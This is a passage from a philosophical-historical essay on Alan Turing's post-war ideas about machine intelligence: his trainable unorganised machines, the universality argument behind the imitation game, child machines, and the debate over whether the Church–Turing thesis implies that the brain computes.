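Unit 5, for example, takes its inputs from unit 2 and from itself. Both are 1 at the first moment, so unit 5 is 0 at the second. From the fourth moment on, the machine alternates between two patterns. A machine with many units can behave in far more complicated ways, and Turing thought this kind of machine was about the simplest possible model of a nervous system with randomly arranged nerve cells.

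To make such a network trainable, he put a small switching circuit on every connection. A teacher can set it either to pass signals on with 0 and 1 swapped, or to send a constant 1, which in effect cuts the connection. Turing claimed that with enough units, a suitable choice of settings would produce a universal machine with a limited memory, but left out the proof. The claim needs correcting because, as Copeland points out in his introduction to the report in *The Essential Turing*, no network built strictly to this description can detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Letting connections also pass signals on unchanged solves the problem.

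Setting every connection by hand is not much like teaching, so Turing tried another design with only two teaching signals, "pleasure" and "pain". This machine's instruction table has gaps. When the machine reaches a gap, it picks at random between two ways to continue and adds the choice to the table as a tentative entry. A pain signal erases all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent. In a small example that Turing worked through on paper, the machine soon got stuck repeating the same two actions until one pain signal broke the cycle.

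He also trained a larger paper version, with an added memory, into a universal machine, but found his own method "a little disappointing". He first applied pain continuously for thousands of steps and recorded what the machine did until he had worked out its internal layout. Then he decided what the finished table should contain, and used pain and pleasure to put it there. A child's teacher has no complete plan of the child's brain, so the procedure looks more like a slow way of writing a program. Turing wanted to try more realistic teaching methods, but the work was too laborious by hand. He hoped to program both the machine and its teacher into a computer, leave them running, and check on them later like an "inspector of schools".

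Turing meant these machines to help explain people. He suggested that an infant's cortex starts out as an unorganised machine and that "suitable interfering training" can organise it. He argued that breathing and sneezing have their own fixed circuits, but that French and English speakers differ because of their training, not because different parts of their brains developed. He also thought that evolution could produce a random network more easily than an elaborate circuit. This is the nearest he came in these years to the explanation claim. His hypothesis is reasonable, but his evidence shows only that the cortex can learn, which many kinds of system can do.

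Turing also did not think that training of this kind would be enough. He argued that an adult whose cortex was only a universal machine would have no common sense and would obey the most ridiculous orders. When the orders ran out, they would sink into a coma or follow a standing instruction, such as eating. Turing joked that some people are rather like this, but said that most behave quite differently.

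### Search and a game of chess

Turing suggested that the missing initiative might consist largely of search. Many problems have the form "find a number *n* such that…", and Turing thought it safe to assume for the time being that all problems could be put in this form. Finding a program is one example, since every program can be given a code number. Testing the numbers in order is hopeless, because the right one would typically lie between 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A computer could instead search through proofs in a logical system until it proved that some number was a solution.

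Hodges compares the initiative of 1948 with the intuition of Turing's 1939 paper, but the comparison is only partly right. The bystander in the letter to Newman looked for something that a routine test would confirm, and Turing called this ingenuity, the faculty he already thought a machine could replace. Intuition, in his earlier sense, was needed to judge whether the methods of checking were sound. In 1948 he no longer gave it a separate place. He dealt with Gödel's theorem by saying that intelligence does not require freedom from error, and otherwise relied on search and training.

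Turing's report ends with an experiment that resembles the imitation game. A and C are rather poor chess players, and B operates a "paper machine", Turing's name for a person carrying out a written program. C sits in a different room and plays against either A or the program, with the moves sent between the rooms. Turing wrote that C "may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing". He had done a less tidy version of the experiment himself, but gave no details of the players or the results.

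The arrangement combines ideas from the two papers, because B is a human computer of the kind Turing analysed in 1936 and takes the machine's part in a guessing game. It also shows that the player's behaviour need not reveal where the intelligence is. Turing advised that B be a mathematician and a chess player, but only so that B could work fast enough, since the program chooses the moves.

Turing used the experiment to illustrate that whether we call something intelligent depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He did not present it as a test for intelligence. We are not tempted to call something intelligent if we can predict what it will do, or if it seems to have no plan. One person may therefore find a machine intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does not. Taken at face value, this makes C's confusion weak evidence about the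 program, because C might stop being confused after reading the program. It also seems to conflict with Turing's 1947 lecture, where he said we would be obliged to call a self-improving machine intelligent. The two remarks are consistent if the obligation comes partly from surprise, but he did not explain this.

### How much of the plan was Turing's?

Historians disagree about how far Turing had moved from rule-following to a theory of the whole mind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hodges argues that by 1945 Turing was convinced that computable operations could account for every mental function of the brain, and had given up the uncomputable intuition of his doctoral thesis. The 1948 report is good evidence for this, because Turing wanted to run his unorganised machines on an ordinary computer, so he clearly did not think that learning or originality required anything uncomputable.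 The 1945 date is less certain, because in the design report he claims only that a machine might display intelligence in chess, and his letter to Ashby is about modelling.

The logician Barry Cooper puts more emphasis on what machines cannot do. In *The Incomputable Alan Turing*, Cooper (2012) treats incomputability as a theme of both Turing's work and his life. He quotes a letter from about 1932, written after the death of a school friend, in which Turing suggested that the will can affect atoms in the brain and that a living body can hold on to a "spirit". In *Incomputability After Alan Turing*, Cooper (2013) also says that the 1939 paper describes well how mathematicians discover a theorem creatively and only afterwards find a mechanical route to it.

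Both texts show that Turing did not start out as a mechanist about the mind, but they are poor evidence for what he thought after the war. The 1947 lecture and the 1948 report give a better reason for caution, because Turing did not write in either that the mind is a Turing machine. He wrote that "in so far as a man is a machine" he is one subject to a great deal of interference, from teachers, other people and the senses. An ordinary Turing machine works alone from a fixed table, and Turing thought a person comes close to this only when concentrating.

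Copeland gives the oracle a larger role. According to Hodges, Copeland suggested in 1998 that an oracle could be a "black box" component in a new class of machines. Hodges objects that an oracle is infinitely more powerful than anything in a computer and that Turing said it could not be a machine. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because Turing may have used "machine" to mean only a Turing machine. But Turing makes no use of the oracle in the 1947 lecture or the 1948 report, where it would have been useful if he had thought brains contained one. In his introduction to *The Essential Turing*, Copeland calls Turing a leading early exponent of the theory that the brain is "in effect a digital computer", so he and Hodges disagree more about the oracle than about Turing's post-war views.

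The imitation game has a separate history. In 1948 Turing listed five fields in which a machine without a body might exercise its powers, including games, cryptography and mathematics. He thought that learning languages would be the most impressive and most human of them, but that it depended too much on sense organs and movement. Two years later he made conversation the test. Bernardo Gonçalves traces the game to Turing's disputes with the physicist Douglas Hartree, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, and the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who denied that a machine without feelings could equal a brain. Hodges also says that discussions with Polanyi prompted the 1950 paper. These disputes would explain why Turing moved from chess, which suited his machines, to conversation, which sceptics would find harder to dismiss.

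Robin Gandy's memories support the same reading. Gandy said that Turing intended the 1950 paper less as a deep contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda", to persuade people that computers could behave intelligently. He remembered Turing reading parts of it aloud, always with a smile and sometimes with a giggle. Turing could still have meant what he wrote, and the 1948 report shows that he had worked seriously on these questions before he tried to persuade others. But because he was writing to persuade, he may have chosen a vivid example over a complete argument.

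From about 1946, Turing had a single programme, which was to give a universal machine a large memory and make it intelligent by training it. The universal machine of 1936 was essential to this plan, and the imitation game of 1950 came later as a way to test whether the plan had worked. His theory of the brain was a working hypothesis, and in a 1951 broadcast he still treated it as an open question whether anyone could in principle predict a brain's behaviour by calculation. Later readers who go straight from the 1936 paper to the 1950 one, and conclude that the mind is a computer program, leave out the training and treat his hypothesis as an established result.

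## How does the argument from universality and imitation run?

Turing used universality in the 1950 paper to settle which machines may play the imitation game. He wanted to allow every engineering technique, even one that the engineers could not fully explain, but exclude "men born in the usual manner", and he could not find a definition that did both. Requiring all the engineers to be of one sex would not be enough, because they might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, and nobody would want to call that constructing a thinking machine. He therefore admitted only digital computers, and showed in sections 4 and 5 that this restriction is much less severe than it looks.

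Turing gave the same reasoning in a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, on 15 May 1951, this time applying it directly to brains. The talk was the third of five by British computer pioneers. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reconstructs the series from the surviving transcripts. Listeners heard repeated warnings against newspaper talk of "electronic brains", but Turing thought the description "not altogether unreasonable".

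### The argument step by step

The paper and the talk together give an argument with seven steps:

1. A table of states, inputs and outputs fully describes any discrete-state machine that has finitely many states.
2. Anyone who has the table, and knows the starting state and the inputs, can calculate what the machine will do.
3. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can do this calculation and print the results.
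4. So a digital computer with the right program can give the same answers as any discrete-state machine.
5. So if any discrete-state machine would do well in the imitation game, a digital computer with enough storage and speed and the right program would also do well.
6. A human brain is a machine that takes in data and gives out answers, and calculation can in principle predict its behaviour.
7. So a digital computer with enough storage and speed and the right program would behave like a brain.

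The 1950 paper goes as far as the fifth step, and the talk adds the last two. In the talk Turing also put the argument as a conditional: if we can appropriately call any machine a brain, we can call any digital computer one. He admitted that this sounds startling. He meant that the Manchester computer differed from a brain in its size and program, not that it was already a brain.

In the nineteenth century Charles Babbage planned the Analytical Engine, a digital computer made of wheels and cards, but never completed it. Ada Lovelace wrote in a memoir about the Engine that it had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing answered that if any discrete-state machine can think for itself, the Engine could have done so too, given enough storage and speed, because it was universal. He also argued that the use of electricity in both brains and computers, which impressed some people, is only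 a superficial similarity. The Engine was not electrical, yet in principle it could compute whatever an electrical computer can.

Turing was less careful about whether the computer would be a brain or only behave like one. In one sentence of the talk, he said that a computer that imitates a brain "will also be a brain", and in the next that it "will behave like a brain". The first claim follows from the second only with another premise, that anything which gives a brain's answers counts as a brain. Turing seems to have partly noticed this, because later in the talk he said he was speaking "more briefly, if less accurately" when he described imitating a brain as thinking. He also described a case in which the extra premise would fail. If people have free will but nothing in their behaviour reveals it, he said, then a machine that imitates them is "a mere sham", however good the imitation.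 The list above therefore covers only behaviour, which is all the simulation claim needs.

### A wheel, a lever and a lamp

Turing's example of a discrete-state machine is a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second. Someone outside can stop it with a lever, and a lamp lights in one of the three positions. The full table is short:

| State now | Next state if the lever is off | Next state if the lever is on | Lamp |
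|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | q2 | q1 | off |
| q2 | q3 | q2 | off |
| q3 | q1 | q3 | on |

A simple program that imitates the wheel needs only ten places in a computer's store, besides the instructions, though Turing did not write one out. Places 1 to 3 hold the next states when the lever is off (2, 3, 1), and places 4 to 6 hold the next states when it is on (1, 2, 3). Places 7 to 9 hold the lamp's signal in each state (0, 0, 1), and place 10 holds the present state.

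Each second, the computer takes the present state, adds 3 if the lever is on, and looks in the place with that number. It copies what it finds into place 10 as the new state. Then it adds 6 to the new state, looks in that place, and prints "on" for a 1 or "off" for a 0. If it starts in state 1, a run might go like this:

| Second | Lever | Place it looks in | New state | Prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
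| 1 | off | 1 | 2 | off |
| 2 | off | 2 | 3 | on |
| 3 | on | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 | on |
| 4 | off | 3 | 1 | off |
| 5 | off | 1 | 2 | off |

An interrogator who could work the lever but saw only typed reports of the lamp could not tell the wheel from the computer. To imitate another machine with three states and a lever, the computer needs different numbers in places 1 to 9, but no new parts.

A different program could do equally well by counting the seconds during which the lever was off, dividing the total by three, and printing "on" whenever the remainder was 2. The two programs would always give the same answers, even though one looks them up and the other calculates them. So even a perfect imitation of the wheel does not show how the wheel works, and the same would be true of a perfect imitation of a person.

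Turing compared this kind of prediction with Laplace's idea that someone who knew the position and velocity of every particle could work out the whole future. Discrete-state machines are much easier to predict, because small errors do not grow. If the wheel stops slightly short of its second position, it is still in q2, and the next click takes it to q3. Turing wrote that in the universe as a whole, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He admitted that, strictly speaking, no machine is a discrete-state machine, since everything moves continuously. A light switch passes through positions between on and off, but for most purposes we can ignore them.

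### Why a table is not a program

Turing measured a machine's size by its "storage capacity", the base-two logarithm of its number of states. This is roughly how many binary digits it takes to record which state the machine is in. The wheel has three states, so its capacity is about 1.6. The Manchester machine had a capacity of about 165,000, or 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ states, which is about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The number is so large because the store must be able to hold anything that a human computer might have written on paper. Turing imagined 100 sheets with 50 lines each and room for 30 digits on a line. That makes 150,000 digits, which can be written in 10¹⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ways. This is about the number of states of three Manchester machines together, because combining machines multiplies their numbers of states.

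Nobody could write out a table with 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ lines, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The third step of the argument would therefore be useless in practice if the computer had to store the whole table, as it does with the wheel. But a short rule can usually replace an enormous table. One of Turing's sample instructions is to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in position 4302. In code this is 6809430217, where the 17 stands for the operation. If each position holds ten digits, the machine might have to add any of 10²⁰ pairs of numbers, and this one ten-digit instruction covers them all.

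Instructions can also send the machine back to an earlier point, so that it repeats steps until a condition is met. Turing compared this with a mother who wants her son to call at the cobbler's every morning. Instead of asking him each day, she can put up a notice in the hall telling him to call there and to destroy the notice once he has brought the shoes home. Max Newman, in a BBC talk a week before Turing's, thought the essential property of computers was "being able to do a big job from a few instructions". If a machine needed a tape of 100,000 instructions to do 100,000 sums, he said, the person who punched the tape might as well do the sums by hand.

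Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, prints a letter of June 1951 in which Turing discussed with the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley how large a machine must be to imitate another. A finite machine left to itself must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. In theory this makes it easy for one machine to imitate another. But Turing wrote that with this technique the size of the imitating machine grows exponentially with the size of the machine it imitates. He thought Worsley could probably prove that a fixed multiple of the size is enough. For a machine with a capacity of 165,000 binary digits, a multiple of ten would require 1.65 million, while exponential growth would require something like 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰.

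Every discrete-state machine with finitely many states has a table, so if such a machine could win the game, there is a table for winning it. But every program for winning may be too large to store, and even a small one may be too slow. In a 1952 discussion that Jack Copeland quotes in his introduction to Turing's paper, Newman said he could write a routine in an hour or two to find the best move in chess by analysing every possible variation, but that it would take thousands of millions of years to run. Turing replied that all the real technical difficulty lay in this question of time.

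Universality means that imitating a more complicated brain takes a larger computer and a more complicated program, but not a more complicated computer. Somebody still has to find the program. In the talk, Turing compared this task with writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island. The writer is short of paper, but the more fundamental problem is not knowing what to write. Universality corresponds to knowing how to write and knowing that books can hold most kinds of knowledge.

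### What Turing admitted he was assuming

Turing told his radio audience that the argument "involves several assumptions which can quite reasonably be challenged". One is that a brain is more like a calculating machine than a bulldozer. A digital computer can replace any machine that takes in data and later prints out results, but it can't replace a bulldozer, a steam engine or a telescope. He thought this assumption merely reflected his subject, since he was talking about mechanical versions of brains and not of feet or jaws. Jones points out that the step from machines to brains depends on a view of the brain that remains controversial, though it has a long history in materialist philosophy. The assumption is easiest to accept for the imitation game, where the brain has to produce typed answers, and less obvious for everything else a brain does, such as keeping a body upright.

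Turing also assumed that calculation can in principle predict what a brain will do. He said that nobody knew how to do this, and that the physicist Sir Arthur Eddington had argued that the indeterminacy principle in quantum mechanics made it impossible even in theory. If physical events in the brain are partly a matter of chance, no amount of information about the brain now will settle what it does next.

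This doubt is less damaging than it looks, because the game does not require exact prediction. In another letter to Worsley, from about the same time as the talk, Turing considered nerve cells that behave partly at random. He wrote that if what we know about these cells can be described with probabilities, a large and fast enough computer can "calculate random samples" of what a brain made of them would do. That is enough for the game, where the machine has to type a typical human reply rather than the exact sentence a particular person would have typed. The doubt would be serious if no computer could calculate even the probabilities. Whether physics allows such uncomputable probabilities is a question about the physical Church–Turing thesis, which Turing did not defend in the talk.

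Turing seems to have kept worrying about it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hodges takes the remark about Eddington as the start of Turing's late work on quantum measurement, and suggests that he was probably looking for a theory that would make measurement predictable and computable. In a 1953 letter, Turing admitted to Robin Gandy that his attempts at a new quantum mechanics were not really succeeding.

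The last assumption was that the computer has enough storage and speed. Turing thought that the computers of 1951 were probably fast enough, but that imitating a human brain would take one at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester machine. In the 1950 paper he had quoted estimates of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits for the brain's capacity, and he preferred the lower figures. He thought that most of this capacity holds visual impressions, so he would be surprised if playing the game well took more than 10⁹ digits, at least against a blind opponent. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹. These were guesses, but storage is no longer the obstacle it was. Any modern phone holds far more than 10⁹ binary digits, which is about 125 megabytes.

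Turing ended this part of the talk by saying that the wisest objection to calling computers brains is that nobody knows how to program them to behave like brains. He fully agreed with this objection.

### The continuity of the nervous system

The wheel jumps from one position to the next, but nerve cells do not work like that. In the 1950 paper Turing wrote that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine", because a small error in the information about the size of an impulse reaching a nerve cell may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. A critic might conclude that no discrete-state machine can imitate a nervous system.

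Turing replied that the interrogator could not take advantage of the difference. His example was the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, and some models of which type out their answers. Suppose the interrogator asks one for the value of π. A digital computer can't predict exactly what the analyser will type, but it can choose at random from a suitable list:

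| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

These answers average 3.1406 and scatter as one might expect from a slightly inaccurate machine. Turing thought an interrogator would find it very difficult to tell which machine was which.

Universality guarantees that a computer can imitate the wheel by giving exactly the wheel's answers. In the analyser example, imitation means giving only "the right sort of answer", which universality does not guarantee. Turing could write his list of answers because he knew the value of π and roughly how such machines go wrong, but nobody has a list like this for human conversation. So his reply answers the objection that continuity makes imitation impossible, but it doesn't show that imitation is possible.

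Hodges reads the passage as a bare assertion that a program can approximate the physical brain as closely as anyone likes. This reading seems too strong. Turing claimed only that an interrogator who keeps to the conditions of the game could not exploit the difference between the program and the brain, and a program might prevent that without modelling any nerve cells.

The mathematician Giuseppe Longo thinks even the weaker claim fails. In *Randomness, determinism and programs in Turing's test* (2010), he argues from modern work on dynamical systems that one can tell a Turing machine apart from many physical processes. He connects this with the fact that computations are repeatable in a way that physical processes are not. If the interrogator could repeatedly start both players from exactly the same condition, this might well reveal which player is the computer. But nobody can restart a human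 player, and the computer can use random numbers. Longo's argument works better against the idea that a digital computer faithfully models the brain than against the idea that it could carry on a typed conversation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Turing test criticises Turing's reply for a different reason. Someone who believes that only continuous machines can think will conclude that the test is no good if a discrete machine can pass it. The entry suggests that Turing should have asked why anyone would hold that belief. As the philosopher Ned Block has pointed out, nothing in our concept of intelligence rules out a being with digital parts. This is a better answer to that critic, but it concerns whether the machine thinks, so Turing's reply is still the relevant one for the simulation claim.

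### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Another objection starts from the fact that people do not live by a complete set of rules. We can tell drivers to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault might make both appear together. Stopping may be safest, but it may lead to some new difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every case. As he understood his opponents, they went on to argue that a man with a definite set of rules for his life would be no better than a machine, that there are no such rules, and that men therefore cannot be machines.

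The conclusion does not follow. One might as well argue that if Rex is a spaniel then Rex is a dog, that Rex is not a spaniel, and that Rex is therefore not a dog. (Turing called the fallacy an undistributed middle, though logicians would normally call this one denying the antecedent.)

Turing then improved his opponents' argument by separating two kinds of rule. "Rules of conduct" are instructions that a person can be aware of and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". "Laws of behaviour" are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Turing accepted that something is some sort of machine if and only if complete laws of behaviour govern it. The argument is valid if it is about laws of behaviour, but it then assumes that no complete laws of human behaviour exist, and Turing asked how anyone could know that. We can find such laws only by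 scientific observation, and we could never say that we had searched enough.

He supported this with a program he had written for the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not yet tried. Trying every sixteen-figure number, at two seconds each, would take over 500 million years. Someone who only watched the machine's answers might never find the exact laws that governed it.

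This works well as a reply to the objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. If the world is deterministic, laws determine what both people and machines will do, and if it is not, engineers can build chance into machines too.

But two points in Turing's reply raise problems for his own argument. First, he used "machine" for anything that obeys laws of nature, and added that it need not be a discrete-state machine. It is easy to agree that a brain is a machine in this sense, but so is a hurricane. The argument from universality depends on the narrower claim that calculation can reproduce the brain's answers, and someone can accept that the brain obeys laws without accepting this claim. Second, the unpredictable program suggests that watching people, however long, will not be enough to work out a program that imitates them. If nobody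 can recover 1,000 units of program from its answers, there is little hope of recovering a program of 10⁹ digits from conversation, so Turing needed another way to get one.

### Teaching a child machine

Writing the program by hand was not very promising either. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". At his rate, the whole program is roughly 10⁹ digits if they work every day of the year.

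Turing reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. So instead of programming an adult mind, one might program a child's and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that something like it would be easy to program. Teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. The first child machine would probably not be much good, so the experimenter would change it, teach it again and keep the better version. Turing compared this process with evolution, with the experimenter's changes corresponding to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to correct it.

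Rewards and punishments would be part of the teaching, but Turing saw that they would not be enough. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child would take a great many blows to learn the poem "Casabianca" if he had to guess the text and was hit for every wrong guess. The machine therefore also needs "unemotional" channels through which it can take orders in some symbolic language. In one version, it would have a built-in system of logic. If its store contained the facts that the teacher has said "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher says is true, it could derive the order to do its homework, and it would be built to start once it had done so.

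The argument from universality depends on a fixed table, which a machine can have even if it learns. Turing argued that the rules describing how the machine reacts to everything that could happen to it, including its lessons, never change. Learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. The machine is still a discrete-state machine after it has learned, and one table describes its behaviour throughout.

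The plan's great advantage is that it removes the need to understand an adult mind before imitating it. But it depends on the guess that a newborn brain contains little mechanism, and Turing gave no evidence for this. His practical results were also limited. He wrote that he had taught one child machine a few things, by a method "too unorthodox for the experiment to be considered really successful". Copeland thinks the machine was probably the paper machine of 1948, whose finished table Turing had planned in advance. In a Manchester lecture of about 1951, which Gonçalves quotes, Turing described arranging a machine's experiences to build up a structure chosen in advance as "a gross form of cheating", and his own experiment seems to fit that description.

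In the talk Turing also said he believed that trying to make a thinking machine would greatly help us find out how we think. Teaching the machine makes this less straightforward, because its teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on ...", as he had pointed out in the paper. Someone who had taught a machine to converse perfectly would still have to find out how it did so, and then whether people do it the same way.

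### How far the argument goes

Turing opened the last section of the 1950 paper by admitting that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views, and added that if he had, he would not have taken such pains over the mistakes in opposing views. The paper's proportions reflect this. By Gonçalves's count, Turing devoted a little over three pages to proposing the game, six to digital computers and their universality, and more than eighteen to objections and learning machines.

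The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Turing may have understated his case, because we also judge by behaviour when we decide that other people think, and because later theories of mind made it more plausible that a computer could have a mind. Both points help to show that a machine that did well in the game would deserve some credit, but they give no reason to expect that a machine will do well. Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for that expectation would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

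In the meantime, Turing offered some comparisons, which he described as "recitations tending to produce belief". One compared the mind to an onion. When we can explain some of the mind's operations mechanically, we say that they are not the real mind but only a skin that we must strip off to reach it. Under that skin we find another, and so on. Eventually we find either the real mind or a skin with nothing inside, in which case the whole mind is mechanical. Turing did not claim to know which we would find, and he added that even a wholly mechanical mind would not be a discrete-state machine.

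By Turing's own account, the universality argument applies to a discrete-state machine, or a program with a random element, that gives the same sort of answers as a person, and not directly to the brain. If such a machine exists, a digital computer can do what it does. The simulation claim is therefore conditional, and Turing had no proof that such a machine exists. The seven steps also provide no evidence that the brain itself gets its answers by computing, which the explanation claim would need.

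Cooper is therefore right that the 1950 paper neither asks whether the human mind is a Turing machine nor implies that it is. But Cooper also says that Turing never implied that an ordinary Turing machine could model the mind, which is hard to reconcile with Turing's letters to Worsley, which came to light later. In them, Turing wrote that any attempt to draw a sharp line between what machines and brains can do would fail, and that the difference was largely a matter of quantity. He still allowed that we might never have enough storage, or might have enough and never find the program. He expected a successful machine to be "another species of the thinking genus" rather than a copy of a human being.

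## Does the Church–Turing thesis imply that the brain computes?

In his 1951 radio talk, Turing explicitly assumed that calculation can in principle predict what a brain will do. Many later writers have treated this as a result he and Church established in 1936, and some have concluded from it that the brain is a computer. If they were right, the explanation claim would follow from mathematical logic, and nobody would need to study nerve cells to support it.

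### The Primal Story

John Searle (1990) set out the reasoning in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. Searle, a philosopher, rejects the conclusion but tried first to state its appeal as strongly as possible, and called the result the "Primal Story". In outline, it goes like this:

1. For any algorithm, there is a Turing machine that can carry it out. (This is the Church–Turing thesis.)
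2. A universal machine can do whatever any Turing machine does.
3. So one machine can carry out every algorithm.
4. People consciously carry out some algorithms, such as long division, and a computer can carry out the same ones without being conscious.
5. So perhaps the brain also carries out many algorithms unconsciously, for instance when someone understands a sentence or recognises an object.
6. If so, we can find out how the brain works by getting computers to run the same algorithms.

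Defenders of this account can also answer the objection that programs deal only with symbols and not with what they mean. Logicians have shown that, within limits, rules about the form of sentences can produce the inferences that their meanings justify. From "all A are B" and "this is an A", a machine can derive "this is a B" without using the meanings of A and B. If the brain stores thoughts as something like sentences, such rules might be enough to explain how one thought leads to another.

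The first four steps are hard to dispute once we accept the thesis. The fifth is only a guess, but it leads to a research programme. Programmers try to write programs that match human performance, perhaps by passing the Turing test, and psychologists then look for evidence that people use the same internal processes as the programs.

Told this way, the story contains no fallacy. Universality makes the guess attractive, because a single kind of machine could run every algorithm the brain might use, but it is not evidence that the brain uses any. Searle noticed that writers often turn the guess into a conclusion by assuming that anyone who denies that the brain is a computer must believe in an immaterial soul. But the liver is purely physical, and few people think it is a computer.

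### The Churchlands' claim

In the same year, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990) made a bolder claim in *Could a Machine Think?*, an article for *Scientific American*. They wrote that Church's thesis and Turing's universal machine together entail that a standard digital computer, given the right program and enough memory and time, "can compute any rule-governed input-output function". They concluded that such a computer could pass the Turing test, and could do equally well if it used sight and speech instead of typed messages.

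The Churchlands' inference concerns the simulation claim, and they did not conclude that the brain works like a standard computer. They stressed that the brain handles millions of signals in parallel and that its nerve cells respond by degrees, and they thought conventional programs had the wrong design for the job.

Even so, the inference fails, because some functions follow an exact rule that no computer can compute. Suppose we list every program that takes in whole numbers, and write down what each one answers. The list might begin like this:

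| | Given 1 | Given 2 | Given 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Program 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 3 | 0 | 0 | never answers |
| **New function** | **1** | **0** | **0** |

The new function's value for a number *n* is 1 if program *n* answers 0 when given *n*, and 0 otherwise. The function therefore differs from program 1 when given 1, from program 2 when given 2, and so on. Since the list contains every program, no program computes the new function. The same method works on any list of functions of this kind, so there are far more functions than programs.

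The Churchlands did qualify their argument, admitting that nobody knows which function would produce a conscious person's conversation but calling it "presumably effective", meaning that a rote procedure could presumably compute it. With that qualification the argument is valid. But a sceptic doubts that any rote procedure could produce human conversation, and neither Church nor Turing had proved that one could.

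An easier argument, which does not need the thesis, covers typed conversations of limited length. Only finitely many exchanges are possible in such a conversation, so a finite table could in principle list a suitable reply to each, and a computer with enough storage could look the replies up. But the table would be far too large to build, and we would learn nothing about how people converse by looking up replies in it.

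### The Church–Turing fallacy

In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, Copeland (1998) uses the name "Church–Turing fallacy" for the belief that the thesis, or a theorem of Church's or Turing's, guarantees that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. The thesis covers only calculating by rote, not everything else that people do or what their nerve cells do while they calculate.

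Searle is one of Copeland's main examples, though he criticizes the Primal Story. Searle thought it trivially true that a computer can simulate the brain, because "according to Church's thesis" a computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps. Copeland replies that the thesis covers only steps that a human clerk could carry out. Turing's oracle machine also works step by step from a finite program, but one of its steps is to obtain an answer that no Turing machine can compute. If Searle's version of the thesis were true, a Turing machine could simulate the oracle machine and so compute that answer, which is a contradiction.

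The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird listed three options for anyone who thinks that science can explain consciousness. The brain might be a computer equivalent to some Turing machine. It might not be a computer, but a Turing machine might still be able to simulate it perfectly, as some people think one could simulate a hurricane. Or no computer might be able to simulate everything it does. Copeland adds that the brain might be an oracle machine, or something else that only an oracle machine could simulate. He offers no evidence that the brain contains an oracle, but he needs to show only that these options are logically possible. They are far-fetched but possible, so the Church–Turing thesis cannot show that a Turing machine is enough to simulate the brain.

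The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related mistake, which it calls the "equivalence fallacy". Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, pointed out that many different definitions of computability pick out the same functions, and took this to show that all general notions of a machine have the same limits. But the definitions were attempts to capture what a person can calculate by rote. Their agreement is evidence that they succeeded, but it isn't evidence that no machine can do more than such a person.

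The fallacy can appear even in the work of people who understand it. In a blog post, *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini describes receiving a new encyclopedia of the philosophy of science in 2006. He was astonished to read in his own entry on artificial intelligence that if Turing's thesis is correct, computers "can reproduce mental processes".

### Two arguments from rote procedures

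A year later, Piccinini (2007) published a detailed refutation, *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*. Piccinini allows one legitimate use of the thesis. If nerve cells compute in the ordinary mathematical sense, a Turing machine can compute the same functions. But this assumes that nerve cells compute. Piccinini examines three arguments meant to avoid that assumption. Two of them rest on the claim that mental processes, or at least good theories of them, consist of rote procedures.

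The first is by Judson Webb, who in 1980 extended Turing's analysis of the human computer to people in general. Webb proposed that a person has only finitely many internal states, can distinguish only finitely many states of the environment, and has only finitely many basic behaviours. He also proposed that the person's internal state and environment together determine the person's behaviour and next internal state. If all this is true, a finite table describes the person, and a Turing machine can follow it.

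Piccinini objects that Turing's reasons for these limits hold only for calculation. Outside calculation, physicists normally describe objects as having a continuous range of states, and neuroscientists describe nerve cells the same way. Webb also wrote that it is hard to imagine organisms at the dawn of evolution that were not mechanical, but this is weak evidence for such a specific claim.

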